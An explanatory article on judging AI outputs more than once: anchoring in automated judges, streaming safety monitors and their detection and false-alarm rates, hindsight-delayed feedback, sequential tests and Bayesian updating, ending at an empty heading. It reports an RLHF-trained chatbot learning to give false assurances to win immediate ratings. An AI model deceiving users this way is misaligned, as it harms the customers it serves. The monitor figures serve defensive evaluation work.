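# Re-evaluating AI outputs as new context arrives, and whether first verdicts bias later ones

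## What it means to judge an AI output more than once

Re-evaluation means judging an AI system's output again with information that the first judgement lacked. The output may be an answer, a summary, a piece of software or a long run of actions, and the judge may be a person or another AI system. Much of the important information about an output arrives late. Tests finish after the code is written, a second reader spots what the first one missed, and customers complain weeks afterwards. New information raises the questions of how far the verdict should change and whether the earlier verdict biases the later one. Psychologists have studied this bias in people since the 1970s, and computer scientists now study it in AI systems that grade other AI systems' work.

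### One change, judged three times

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a payment service that charges customers' cards through a bank. Sometimes the bank's reply does not arrive in time and the payment fails. The company asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits software and submits the result for approval, to make the service retry after a timeout.

A reviewer first judges an AI agent's code change from the code alone. The code is tidy and handles the timeout, so the reviewer accepts it. An hour later, the reviewer sees that all the tests pass and accepts the change again. The third judgement comes after the change has been in use for a week. By then the logs show that several customers have paid twice. The bank had taken the first payment but its reply was lost, so the retry charged the card again.

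The first two verdicts are provisional, meaning that the reviewer issues them while still expecting relevant information. The reviewer issues a final verdict when a rule fixed in advance marks the review as complete, which here might be after seven days of use. A final verdict can still be corrected. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes one such correction. The company had advised developers to adopt SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that uses tests to grade coding agents. It then audited the benchmark, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the advice.

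Suppose the company brings in a second engineer for the third judgement. If she sees the code, the test results and the logs but not the two earlier verdicts, she is doing a fresh review. If she also sees that a colleague accepted the change twice, she is doing an informed review. The two kinds of review differ only in whether she sees the earlier verdicts, so a fresh reviewer can still have all the evidence.

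One person can judge something afresh and then reconsider it in light of an earlier verdict. In OpenAI's audit, five software engineers examined each suspect task and formed their own view from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before using an automated pipeline's analysis. Their first judgments were probably not completely fresh, because they received only tasks that an automated filter had flagged, and anyone who knew this already had a hint of the earlier verdict.

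### Automated judges and where their verdicts go

An automated judge is a language model that scores or classifies the output of an AI system. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic arrangement as

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the output under judgement, C is the context that somebody supplies with it (a scoring guide, a reference answer, part of a log) and ŷ is the verdict, which may be a score, a preference between two outputs or a written critique. Apart from what the model learned in training, x and C are all it has to go on. Two things follow for repeated judgement. An old score that a pipeline leaves in C is one more input to the new verdict, whether or not anyone meant it to be. And a fact that is missing from both x and C cannot affect the verdict at all, which is a serious limit for software, since the text of a program does not record what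 happens when it runs. You and colleagues describe a newer kind of judge that gathers evidence for itself, for instance by running the code or opening other files, before it decides. With such a judge new context arrives in the middle of a single evaluation.

Developers use verdicts on AI outputs to compare models on benchmarks, supply the reward in reinforcement learning and filter machine-written training data. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) adds test suites that decide whether a release may go out and monitors that watch a deployed application for policy violations or a drop in quality. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) also lists content moderation and gates in refinement loops. A gate accepts work that scores above a threshold and sends the rest back to be revised and scored again. Repeated judgement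 is therefore routine in these loops, and the previous score may still be in the context as a label on the revision.

How hard it is to correct a wrong provisional verdict also depends on where the verdict is used. A developer can recompute a benchmark table in an afternoon, but undoing a reward that has already shaped a model's weights is much harder.

### Kinds of later context

Some context that arrives after a first verdict has no bearing on whether the verdict was right. Context is evidence about an output if it is more likely to appear when the output is sound than when it is faulty, or the reverse. Bayes's rule determines how strongly that evidence should count. The usual kinds of later context differ considerably by this standard.

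| Later context | In the payment example | Evidence about the change? |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the output | A second file, which the agent had not finished when the reviewer read the first | Yes: it is part of the thing under judgement |
| Further conversation | The product manager adds that refunds must retry too | Only where it adds facts; a new requirement alters the standard |
| Tool and test results | The test suite passes | Yes, but fallible |
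| Other reviewers' opinions | A colleague has approved the change | Indirectly, depending on what the colleague saw |
| Objections | The agent replies that the reviewer has misread the retry logic | The checkable facts and arguments in it are; insistence is not |
| Observed consequences | The logs show double charges | Yes, and often the strongest, but late |

The product manager's message is easy to mishandle because it enlarges the request. The change may be a good answer to the original request but a poor answer to the enlarged one. A reviewer who moves from "accept" to "return" after reading the message is judging the change against a different request, not correcting an error in the first verdict. The record should show which request each verdict applies to.

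Test results are the evidence software teams rely on most. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) compares them with judging code without running it. Reading the code takes little effort, but the verdict may depend on surface features such as style. Running the code bases the verdict on what the program does, but it requires setting up an environment for each case, and the signal can be brittle.

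Code that passes its tests may still be unfit to merge. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. Their reasons included poor code quality, breaking other code and failing to fix the problem. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the proportion may well differ for current ones, but passing the tests and being fit to merge are different standards whichever model wrote the code. OpenAI's audit found that some tests failed correct code because they demanded details that the task never mentioned, while others checked so little that incomplete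 fixes passed. The payment service's tests also check too little, because none of them simulates a bank that takes the money and then sends no reply.

But a judge that overrules the tests may itself be wrong. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), an automated judge rejected 219 of 504 bug fixes that had passed tests reproducing the bug. Some of those rejections caught fixes that left the root cause in place. But for five fixes, the judge cited compilation errors even though the code had evidently compiled, since it passed the tests. The test results disprove the claim about compilation but don't settle whether the fixes were good.

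Opinions and objections need more care because they can look like evidence without adding any. A colleague's approval is useful evidence if she knows how this bank behaves, and weaker evidence if she only skimmed the same sixty lines. If an agent replies that "the duplicate check is in the other file", the reviewer can look it up. A reply that the code is correct and the reviewer should reconsider adds no evidence if the agent defends everything it submits that way. The number of times the work has been reviewed is also not, on its own, evidence of its quality.

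The strongest evidence of whether an output was judged correctly is what happens after it is accepted, and this evidence overturns acceptances fairly often. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged changes in public repositories for 90 days. Projects reverted 6.1% of the changes made by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those made by another agent, Devin, and 11.5% of those made by people. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) traced code line by line in 182 repositories and found that agent-written code drew corrective work (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) at a rate 46% higher than human-written code. The two studies used different projects, periods and measures, and their results differ on how agents compare with people, but both support the conclusion that acceptance alone does not show that a change will hold up.

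Evidence from consequences is also incomplete. Kraishan detected reverts from the messages programmers attach to their changes, which misses faulty code that somebody quietly rewrote. And a week without double charges is no evidence that the retry code works if the bank answered every request on time, because the code would never have run.

### Anchoring, reasonable reliance and over-correction

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the classic demonstration of anchoring. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. Subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw the wheel show 10 and 45% among those who saw it show 65. Paying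 subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

A second experiment in the same article is closer to a provisional verdict, because the subjects produced the starting point themselves, from an unfinished calculation. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people multiply the first few terms and then adjust too little from the partial result. A reviewer who forms a view from the first file of a change and then reads the rest is in a similar position.

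Researchers disagree about whether anchoring happens because people adjust too little. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues reasoned in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* that, if it does, people with less time to adjust should end up nearer the anchor, but they could not confirm this in four studies with 898 participants. Not every number people see affects their estimates, either. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in a register of replications, lists two failed attempts to show that numbers merely present in the surroundings do so, although one of them found standard anchoring to be robust. The effect seems to depend on whether people have to think about the number explicitly.

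For re-evaluation, it is therefore safer to define anchoring by its result, a later judgement that stays closer to an earlier value than the evidence justifies. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, measure this by comparing two groups of reviewers. The first group scores a paper, receives evidence that corrects a flaw in it, and revises its scores. The second group gets the paper and the correction together from the start. If the first group's revised scores are closer to its initial scores than the second group's scores are, the first group has anchored. The payment company could run the same comparison over many changes, giving some reviewers the code first and the test results later, and others both at once.

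Staying close to an earlier judgement can be reasonable. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, gives the example of a buyer who values a four-bedroom house by starting from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. Unlike the wheel's number, that price carries information. A first verdict on code is usually more like the neighbour's price, so a second reviewer who has little time, or who knows less about payments than the first, may be right to give it considerable weight. But she should not count the same reasons twice, once when she finds them in the code and again because a colleague found them there too.

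Experimenters avoid this difficulty by planting earlier verdicts that carry no information. Kapetanovic and colleagues attached random scores to texts and found that the scores shifted the verdicts of most of the automated judges they tested, though least in code review. This design is less clean than Tversky and Kahneman's in one respect, because their subjects watched the wheel spin, whereas the judges received the random score as though it were a genuine earlier evaluation. Some reliance on a genuine evaluation would have been sensible, but the shift still shows that the judges' verdicts were not independent of the earlier scores.

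The opposite fault is over-correction, in which a judgement moves further than the new evidence justifies. A reviewer who drops a sound criticism because the agent protested has over-corrected. Both faults can occur in one system. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that language models kept their earlier answers too often when they could see those answers, but also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them.

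### The two errors

A procedure for judging an output again can fail by keeping a wrong first verdict or by abandoning a right one. A revision towards the right answer is a corrective change, and one away from it is a corrupting change. Counting revisions without separating the two reveals little, because people disagree even when nothing has gone wrong. METR gave project maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. They were working on old issues without the projects' usual automatic checks, which may explain some of the rejections, but others probably reflect differences in taste.

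Simple arithmetic shows why the balance is delicate. Let a be the share of first verdicts that are right, c the share of wrong verdicts that the second review corrects, and k the share of right verdicts that it corrupts. For accept-or-return decisions, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

If a first reviewer judges 80 of 100 changes correctly, a second review that corrects half of the 20 errors gains 10 correct verdicts. If it also spoils one in ten of the 80 correct verdicts, it loses 8, for a net gain of two. If it spoils one in eight, the net gain is zero. The more accurate the first reviewer is, the smaller the share of correct verdicts the second review can spoil before it cancels its own gains. With 95 correct verdicts out of 100, correcting half the errors gains two or three, and spoiling 3% of the correct ones is enough to cancel that.

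The formula treats all mistakes as equal, but the payment company would not. Returning a sound change causes some delay, while leaving the faulty one in place means customers keep paying twice. The company may therefore reasonably tolerate a fair number of needless reversals from "accept" to "return" in order to catch the faulty change, but far fewer from "return" to "accept".

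## Choosing when to judge and when to call a verdict final

A reviewer can judge an output while the AI system is still producing it, once it is complete, or after people have acted on it. Waiting brings more evidence but leaves less opportunity to prevent harm. A moderator that stops a chatbot mid-answer keeps the rest of a harmful reply from the user, but it has to guess what the rest would have been. A moderator that reads the complete reply doesn't have to guess, but the user has either waited for the check or already read the text. A payment company that judges AI-written retry code after using it can know for certain that the code was faulty, but by then it owes several customers refunds.

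### Judging an unfinished output

Chatbots usually display text as they generate it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but most moderation systems are trained on complete texts. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured how well such a system works on unfinished text. They used macro F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. A detector built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, scored 92.75 on complete responses and 78.60 when it judged the text again after every new token. It still caught 98% of the harmful responses, but it flagged more than a third of the harmless ones.

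Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the complete texts the detector was trained on and the fragments it receives in use. Repeated checking probably contributes too, because a 200-token response gives the detector 200 chances to raise a false alarm.

Their own system, the Streaming Content Monitor, is trained on labels for both individual tokens and whole responses. It stops a response after counting a set number of harmful tokens. All three sizes of the monitor scored above 95, and each came close to or beat a detector of the same size that read complete responses. On average, the monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens. It has to read harmless responses to the end because harmful content could still appear later. Requiring more harmful tokens before stopping raised precision (the share of flagged responses that were harmful) from about 0.84 to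 0.98, but lowered the share of harmful responses caught from about 0.99 to 0.91.

The dataset may make early detection look easier than it is in deployment. About two-thirds of the responses to harmful prompts were harmful, compared with less than 2% of the responses to harmless prompts. The monitor reads the prompt, so it has strong evidence about whether the response will be harmful before the first token arrives.

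A monitor can also forecast where a text is heading. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, contrast this with boundary detection, which looks for the first point at which the text is already unsafe. A reply that begins "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, so a boundary detector may let it pass. Their forecasting system, StreamGuard, estimates

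V(x, y) = E[O(x, y + continuation)]

where x is the prompt, y is the text so far, and O is a safety judge's score between 0 and 1 for the completed response. E stands for the average over plausible continuations. To produce training targets, the researchers had four language models write four continuations each for an unfinished response, scored the 16 results and took the mean. StreamGuard learned to predict that mean from the unfinished text, so it does not have to write continuations when in use.

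The researchers compared it with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a boundary detector of the same size (8 billion parameters), in its strict setting.

| Measure | Boundary detection | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on prompts | 86.7 | 88.2 |
| F1 on streamed responses | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| F1 on the timing test | 95.9 | 97.5 |
| Unsafe responses flagged in time | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Unsafe responses missed | 7.9% | 4.9% |
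| Harmless responses wrongly flagged | 4.6% | 4.5% |

These gains are modest, and the timing test is narrow. "In time" means by the end of the sentence marked as unsafe. That was the first sentence in 91% of cases, so the test provides little evidence about harm that emerges late in a long answer. A related model that read the whole response did slightly better, averaging 83.6 on the streamed-response benchmarks.

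A forecast also depends on which model wrote the continuations used in training. StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of unsafe responses in time when one Llama model wrote all the continuations, and 85.9% when one Qwen model did. A more cautious method, which scored each unfinished text by its worst continuation, raised timely detection to 95.1% but also raised false alarms on harmless responses from 4.5% to 6.8%.

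Once an output is stopped, nobody can check whether the forecast about it was right. An operator who wants to know how often the monitor is wrong should let a random sample of flagged outputs finish, hidden from the user, and judge them once they are complete. This is easy with a coding agent, because nobody has to merge the finished change.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that a monitor should check a chatbot's output once per sentence, because single tokens carry too little meaning and complete responses arrive too late. Their system checks each sentence while the chatbot writes the next one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. Across five benchmarks, it caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. Pausing the chatbot for every check would add an estimated 576 milliseconds to an average response,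 whereas checking in parallel adds 36 milliseconds for most generation speeds.

SentGuard caught more unsafe responses by the second sentence than the token-level Qwen3Guard-Stream on all five benchmarks, though it raised slightly more false alarms on two of them. The two systems had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking by sentence. On one benchmark, training on unfinished responses raised detection within two sentences from 61% to 89%, with the checking interval unchanged. The evidence for checking by sentence is therefore stronger on computation and delay than on accuracy. For code, the equivalent of a sentence is probably a complete function or file, since correct code can look wrong when it is unfinished.

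### Waiting for the consequences

Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare responses and training favours the kind they prefer. Raters usually give their verdict as soon as the conversation ends, so their judgement of advice is partly a prediction of how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. For example, a false assurance that a television has the right resolution can earn a good rating because the buyer doesn't discover the error until the television arrives.

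*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which delays the rating until after a simulated outcome. A customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a language model simulates the result, and the evaluator then rates the service without having to predict the outcome. The simulator may be wrong about the world, but it does not need to be given what the chatbot told the customer, so a false promise does not improve the simulated result.

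The main experiments used an online shop where the chatbot could see the products' features but the customer could not. A larger language model played both the customer and the evaluator during training. When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's actual benefit fell. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots trained from Llama-3-8B, one on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback.

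Right after deciding, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the other. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. Liang and colleagues also scored each decision from −1, for a product that failed the requirement, to 1, for the cheapest product that met it, with 0 for buying nothing. Decisions averaged −0.16 with the first chatbot and 0.43 with the second. Regret rates, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, were 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

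The most telling result is that the first ratings were nearly identical. An evaluator who stopped after those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served its customers better.

However, the shop is a favourable setting for the method because each purchase had one clear requirement and the result was available within minutes. A code change can take weeks to fail, and by then other changes may have contributed to the failure. Simulation shortens the wait only if the simulator includes the relevant failure. For example, a simulated week of payments would have exposed the double charges only if it included the lost reply that the company's tests left out.

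People also see the consequences of only some of their decisions. In the shop study, people who bought nothing received no further information. Similarly, a change that the payment company rejects never reaches a customer, so late evidence can correct wrong acceptances but will leave most wrong rejections undiscovered. Over the years, reviewers who learn only from incidents may become too strict. Running a sample of rejected changes in a test environment would give some evidence about which rejections were wrong.

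### Right, or reasonable at the time

Knowing how a decision turned out makes it harder to judge the person who made it. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it ended badly, even when the decision-maker could not have known that it would. In Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), subjects read about medical decisions and gambles, and rated the thinking behind them more highly when the result was good. The result should have made no difference, because the subjects understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. A bad result can be evidence of poor thinking when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew.

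Hindsight bias affects how predictable a result seems. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), people who learned how a historical episode had ended judged that ending more probable than people who had not did, even when asked to answer as though they did not know it. A reviewer who has seen the double charges may sincerely believe that anyone reading the code would have spotted the problem.

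A review after the fact should therefore assess separately whether the verdict was right and whether it was reasonable given what the reviewer knew or could easily have found out at the time. All the evidence, including the logs, counts toward the first question, and it shows that accepting the payment change was wrong. The logs are irrelevant to the second question. A lost reply after a successful charge is a well-known problem in payment systems, so a payments specialist who accepted the retry code without asking about it was probably careless. If an unannounced change at the bank that week had caused the double charges instead, accepting the code would have been wrong but reasonable.

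A verdict can also be right even when the reviewer had no good reason for it. If a reviewer approves a change without reading it, the change will often work anyway, and teams that investigate only their failures will never notice that the reviewer skipped it.

The company can test whether the first reviewer's decision was reasonable by mixing the original code with changes that went well and giving them all to several reviewers who do not know what happened. If most of them accept the original code, the first reviewer met the usual standard. That standard may still be too low, in which case the company needs a better procedure, such as a required test for lost replies.

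One bad result is weak evidence about a reviewer. Suppose that 2% of carefully reviewed changes fail, 6% of carelessly reviewed changes fail, and one review in ten is careless. After a single failure, the probability that the review was careless rises from 10% to 25%, so the review was still more likely careful. Luck largely averages out over thousands of cases, so it can make sense to train a model on outcomes but not to discipline a reviewer over a single outcome.

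### Allowing "cannot yet be determined"

The reviewer had only the code, and so no evidence of what the bank does after a timeout. If the review form offers only "accept" and "return", the record won't show that this evidence was missing, and an "accept" will look to the next reader just like one backed by thorough testing. A third verdict, "cannot yet be determined", lets the reviewer record that gap.

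People can also use the third verdict to avoid deciding. Whoever gives it should therefore name the missing evidence, the person who will supply it and a date by which somebody will decide even without it. Any status label that users see should reflect this verdict. The company still has to act while the question is open. It might hold the change back, or let it handle 1% of payments while engineers watch for duplicates.

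Automated judges sometimes pick a side even when they have the option not to. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, factual claims with a fixed set of evidence. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. On 35 claims labelled in the dataset as lacking evidence, they chose "supports" or "refutes" between 9% and 29% of the time. On 50 such claims in a second, artificially constructed set, they did so between 38% and 48% of the time.

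Conflicting evidence differs from missing evidence because waiting for more may not help. The models handled both similarly, choosing a side on 21% to 48% of 150 claims labelled as conflicting, even though the instructions described the "conflicting" verdict in detail and included three worked examples of it. When Xu only listed the four options, the rate rose to around 60% for every model.

Two of the models could usually recognise the conflict in cases where they had picked a side. Xu showed each model the same claim and evidence again in a fresh conversation and asked only whether the evidence contained material support on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. The other two models failed Xu's checks for this test, so their results are inconclusive.

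Confidence thresholds and majority voting, two common remedies, gave limited help. A panel of three older models reported an average confidence of 0.90 when it wrongly took a side on conflicting evidence and 0.93 when it correctly took one on clear evidence, so a threshold separates the two cases poorly. Majority voting can also overrule a model that is right. In 13 of 27 cases where the panel wrongly took a side, one model had declined to choose and the other two outvoted it. Letting any single model's report of conflict block a one-sided verdict raised the share of conflicting claims that the panel recognised from 77% to 89%, but cut accuracy on clear claims from 78% to 67%.

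Xu did not confirm the dataset's labels with independent human review, and fact-checking differs from code review, so the exact rates will not carry over. But adding a third option to the form is probably not enough for code review either. The instructions should also define what counts as missing evidence, and the developer should test the judge on cases where "cannot yet be determined" is the right answer. Yu and colleagues built a similar option into SentGuard, whose "uncertain" label lets an operator either keep monitoring or step in early.

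### When to stop looking

The rule for when a verdict is final matters most when evidence arrives as a series of noisy scores, because a team that keeps checking can stop when the scores look good by chance. Suppose the payment company wants to know whether a new version of its coding agent is better than the old one. An automated judge compares pairs of changes, one from each version, and picks a winner. If the versions are equally good, the new one should win about half the time.

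A conventional test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a false difference between equal versions if the team checks the results only once. If the team checks five times, at equal intervals, and stops at the first "significant" result, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% chance of at least one false positive in five separate experiments, because each check includes the earlier data. The chance keeps growing as the team adds checks.

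Group-sequential limits solve this by fixing the number of looks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each one than a single test would. With five looks, Pocock's limits require a p-value below about 0.016 every time. The O'Brien–Fleming limits are very strict at the first look and relax to about 0.041 at the last, which suits a team that wants to stop early only for an overwhelming result. Both keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, but in their basic form they require the team to keep to its schedule.

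E-values let the team look whenever it likes. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It resembles the winnings from a fair bet against the hypothesis. To test a 50% win rate against a suspected 60%, the company starts with 1 and multiplies by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after each win and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after each loss. If the true rate is 50%, the average multiplier is

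0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1

so the bet makes no profit on average. A result called Ville's inequality then gives

P(the running product ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For a false-positive rate α of 5%, the company can stop when the product reaches 20. After 100 comparisons, 62 wins and 38 losses give 1.2⁶² × 0.8³⁸, or about 17, so the company keeps testing. With 63 wins and 37 losses, the product is about 25, and the company can declare the new version better.

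This freedom makes the test somewhat less sensitive. A team that committed to a single look after 100 comparisons could declare an improvement at 59 wins, using a one-sided test. The choice of 60% also matters. If the new version really wins 60% of the time, the product takes about 150 comparisons on average to reach 20. If it wins 55% of the time, the gains and losses almost cancel, and the test may run for a very long time without an answer even though the new version is better. The company therefore also needs to set a maximum number of comparisons. If the test hits that maximum before the product reaches 20, the verdict is "cannot yet be determined", not "the versions are equal".

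The calculation protects against stopping at a convenient moment, but not against a bad judge. If the automated judge favours longer code, an agent that writes longer code will reach 20 without being better. Asking the judge about the same pair ten times doesn't provide ten comparisons, because it mostly measures the judge's noise floor, the rate at which it changes its verdict when given nothing new. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how vision-language models read financial charts, handles related cases by scoring independent blocks instead of counting each item in a block as separate evidence. It also notes that evaluators routinely stop runs early because of budgets, interim results or a provider withdrawing a model.

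Several recent papers apply these tests to AI evaluation. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) estimate a model's benchmark accuracy without asking every question. They run a bet of this kind against every possible accuracy and keep the values that no bet has yet ruled out. This range has at least a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy at every moment, so the evaluator can stop as soon as it is narrow enough. Choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than their more complex selection rules. *CELEUS* (2026) also combines selective testing with e-values, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends them to audits that adapt as they search for failures.

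*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea to decide when to abandon an agent's unfinished work. An automated judge scores the run after every step. The method calculates how many times more probable the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and stops the run if that ratio gets too high. In principle the limit could be 1/α, as in the payment company's test, but the researchers have to estimate the ratio from past runs, and the estimate can be wrong. So they record the highest ratio that each successful past run reached, and set the limit so that few successful runs would cross it.

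On one question-answering dataset, the method was allowed to stop up to 40% of successful runs. It stopped 31% of them and caught 78% of the failing ones. Stopping whenever the judge's score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of the failing runs but also stopped 60% of the successful ones. A 40% allowance is far too loose for most uses, and a stricter limit would catch fewer failures. Still, the comparison shows that applying a simple threshold at every step can produce a false-alarm rate far from the intended one.

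Some panels of language-model judges end their discussion when enough members agree or when the result stops changing (You et al.). This is a sensible way to limit computation, but agreement doesn't show that the verdict is correct, because judges that share a blind spot will also agree quickly.

The payment change needs a simpler rule, because one confirmed double charge is enough to show that the code is faulty. Engineers can therefore check the logs every hour without raising the risk of a false alarm. It is harder to decide when the absence of double charges is reassuring. The retry code may never run in a quiet week, so counting retries in which the bank had already taken the money would be a better rule than waiting seven days. If the code charged the customer again in 1% of those cases, the chance of 300 in a row without a duplicate would be about 5%. The company could make "accept"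 final after 300 such retries without a duplicate charge. If there are still too few after a month, engineers could create the rest in a test environment.

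## How far a verdict should move when new evidence arrives

Each piece of evidence that arrives before a verdict is final should move the reviewer's estimate by the amount Bayes's rule gives. The rule is easiest to use with odds.

Suppose the reviewer thinks the payment change has a 10% chance of containing a fault. The odds of a fault are then 1:9, and the rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

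The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the change is faulty than if it is sound. Suppose that, unlike in the original story, one of the tests fails. The company knows from past changes that this test fails on 60% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones, so the ratio is 6. The odds become 6:9, a probability of 6/15, or 40%.

The next day an engineer finds that the test has been failing at random, regardless of the code. A failure is therefore equally likely for sound and faulty changes, so the ratio should have been 1. The reviewer withdraws the factor of 6, and the estimate returns to 10%. Later, the change passes a trial against a simulated slow bank. If 30% of faulty changes and 90% of sound ones pass that trial, the ratio is 1/3. The odds that the change is faulty fall from 1:9 to 1:27, a probability of about 3.6%.

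This change is faulty, but the trial missed the fault because it did not include a lost reply. The 3.6% estimate was still reasonable, since about one in 28 changes with this record are faulty. If double charges in the logs are 1,000 times more likely with a faulty change than with a sound one, finding them raises the odds of a fault from 1:27 to about 37:1, or 97%. A reviewer who had rounded 3.6% down to zero could not reach 97%, because zero multiplied by any ratio is zero.

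### Keep the evidence as well as the score

The reviewer could undo the failed test's effect because she knew which factor to remove. If the company had stored only the latest score, 40%, nobody could tell how much of it came from the test once the test proved unreliable. The next reviewer would probably start from 40%, and the successful trial would then bring the estimate down to 18%, about five times what it should be. Recording each piece of evidence separately avoids this error.

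| Entry | Source | Ratio | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds 1:9 | The agent's past changes | – | Counts |
| Retry test failed | Monday's test run | 6 | Withdrawn: fails at random |
| Colleague's comment that the retry test fails | Monday's test run | – | Repeats the entry above |
| Trial with a slow bank succeeded | Wednesday's trial | 1/3 | Counts |

The current estimate is the product of the entries that count. If the engineer had found that the test was merely less reliable than the company thought, failing on 30% of sound changes instead of 10%, the reviewer would replace the 6 with a 2 and leave the other entries unchanged.

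The order of the entries should not affect the final estimate, because multiplication gives the same answer in any order. This holds only if the ratio for each new piece takes account of the pieces already counted, since a second test that checks almost the same thing as the first adds little. Language models do not reliably ignore order. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models up to 16 biology results one at a time, asked for a probability after each, and found that the order of the results affected the models' beliefs.

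An automated judge can help estimate the ratios, but it should not see the running score while doing so. Otherwise the old verdict can affect how strong the new evidence looks, and the evidence then seems to confirm the verdict. One of the methods in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) prevents this by removing the probability from the summary of earlier evidence before a model assesses the next item. The model scores how typical the item would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical it would be if the event were not. Asking the model directly for the logarithm of the ratio worked worse, often producing weights that were inflated or had the wrong sign.

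A record also helps when one flaw affects several scores. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) tell raters to note an underlying error once and list every score it affects. When the scoring rules change, they advise keeping the original ratings and reassessing all the affected answers under the new rules. Both pieces of advice would suit the payment company, where the product manager's extra request changed the standard midway, though nobody has yet tested whether raters using the rubric agree with one another.

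### Counting the same fact twice

The same failed retry test might reach the reviewer through the test log, a colleague's comment and the agent's summary. If she counts it as three separate pieces of evidence, she multiplies the odds by 6 three times and arrives at 96% instead of 40%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who makes it when combining her own information with an AI system's, treating agreement between the two as independent confirmation even where they overlap. A stored verdict can lead to the same mistake, because it summarises evidence that the next reviewer will usually see again.

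Counting each source only once avoids double counting, but it can throw away real evidence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide when each has a 65% chance of being right. The amount depends on how strongly the reports' errors are correlated.

| Correlation between the reports | Worth, in independent reports | Estimate after starting from 50% |
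|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

Two colleagues who read the same test log are close to the bottom row, while two who each ran the code on their own machine are nearer the top, even if they are on the same team.

Shao and colleagues then gave such problems to four models, with all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly as they should. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of correlation, and GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability. An instruction to count each source once made Opus and Sol less accurate whenever the reports were not pure copies. It made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies but less accurate when they were independent. A real reviewer seldom knows the correlation. These results show that the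 best models can do the calculation, but not that they would notice the overlap in ordinary comments. The "source" column in the record at least makes the overlap visible.

### The martingale property

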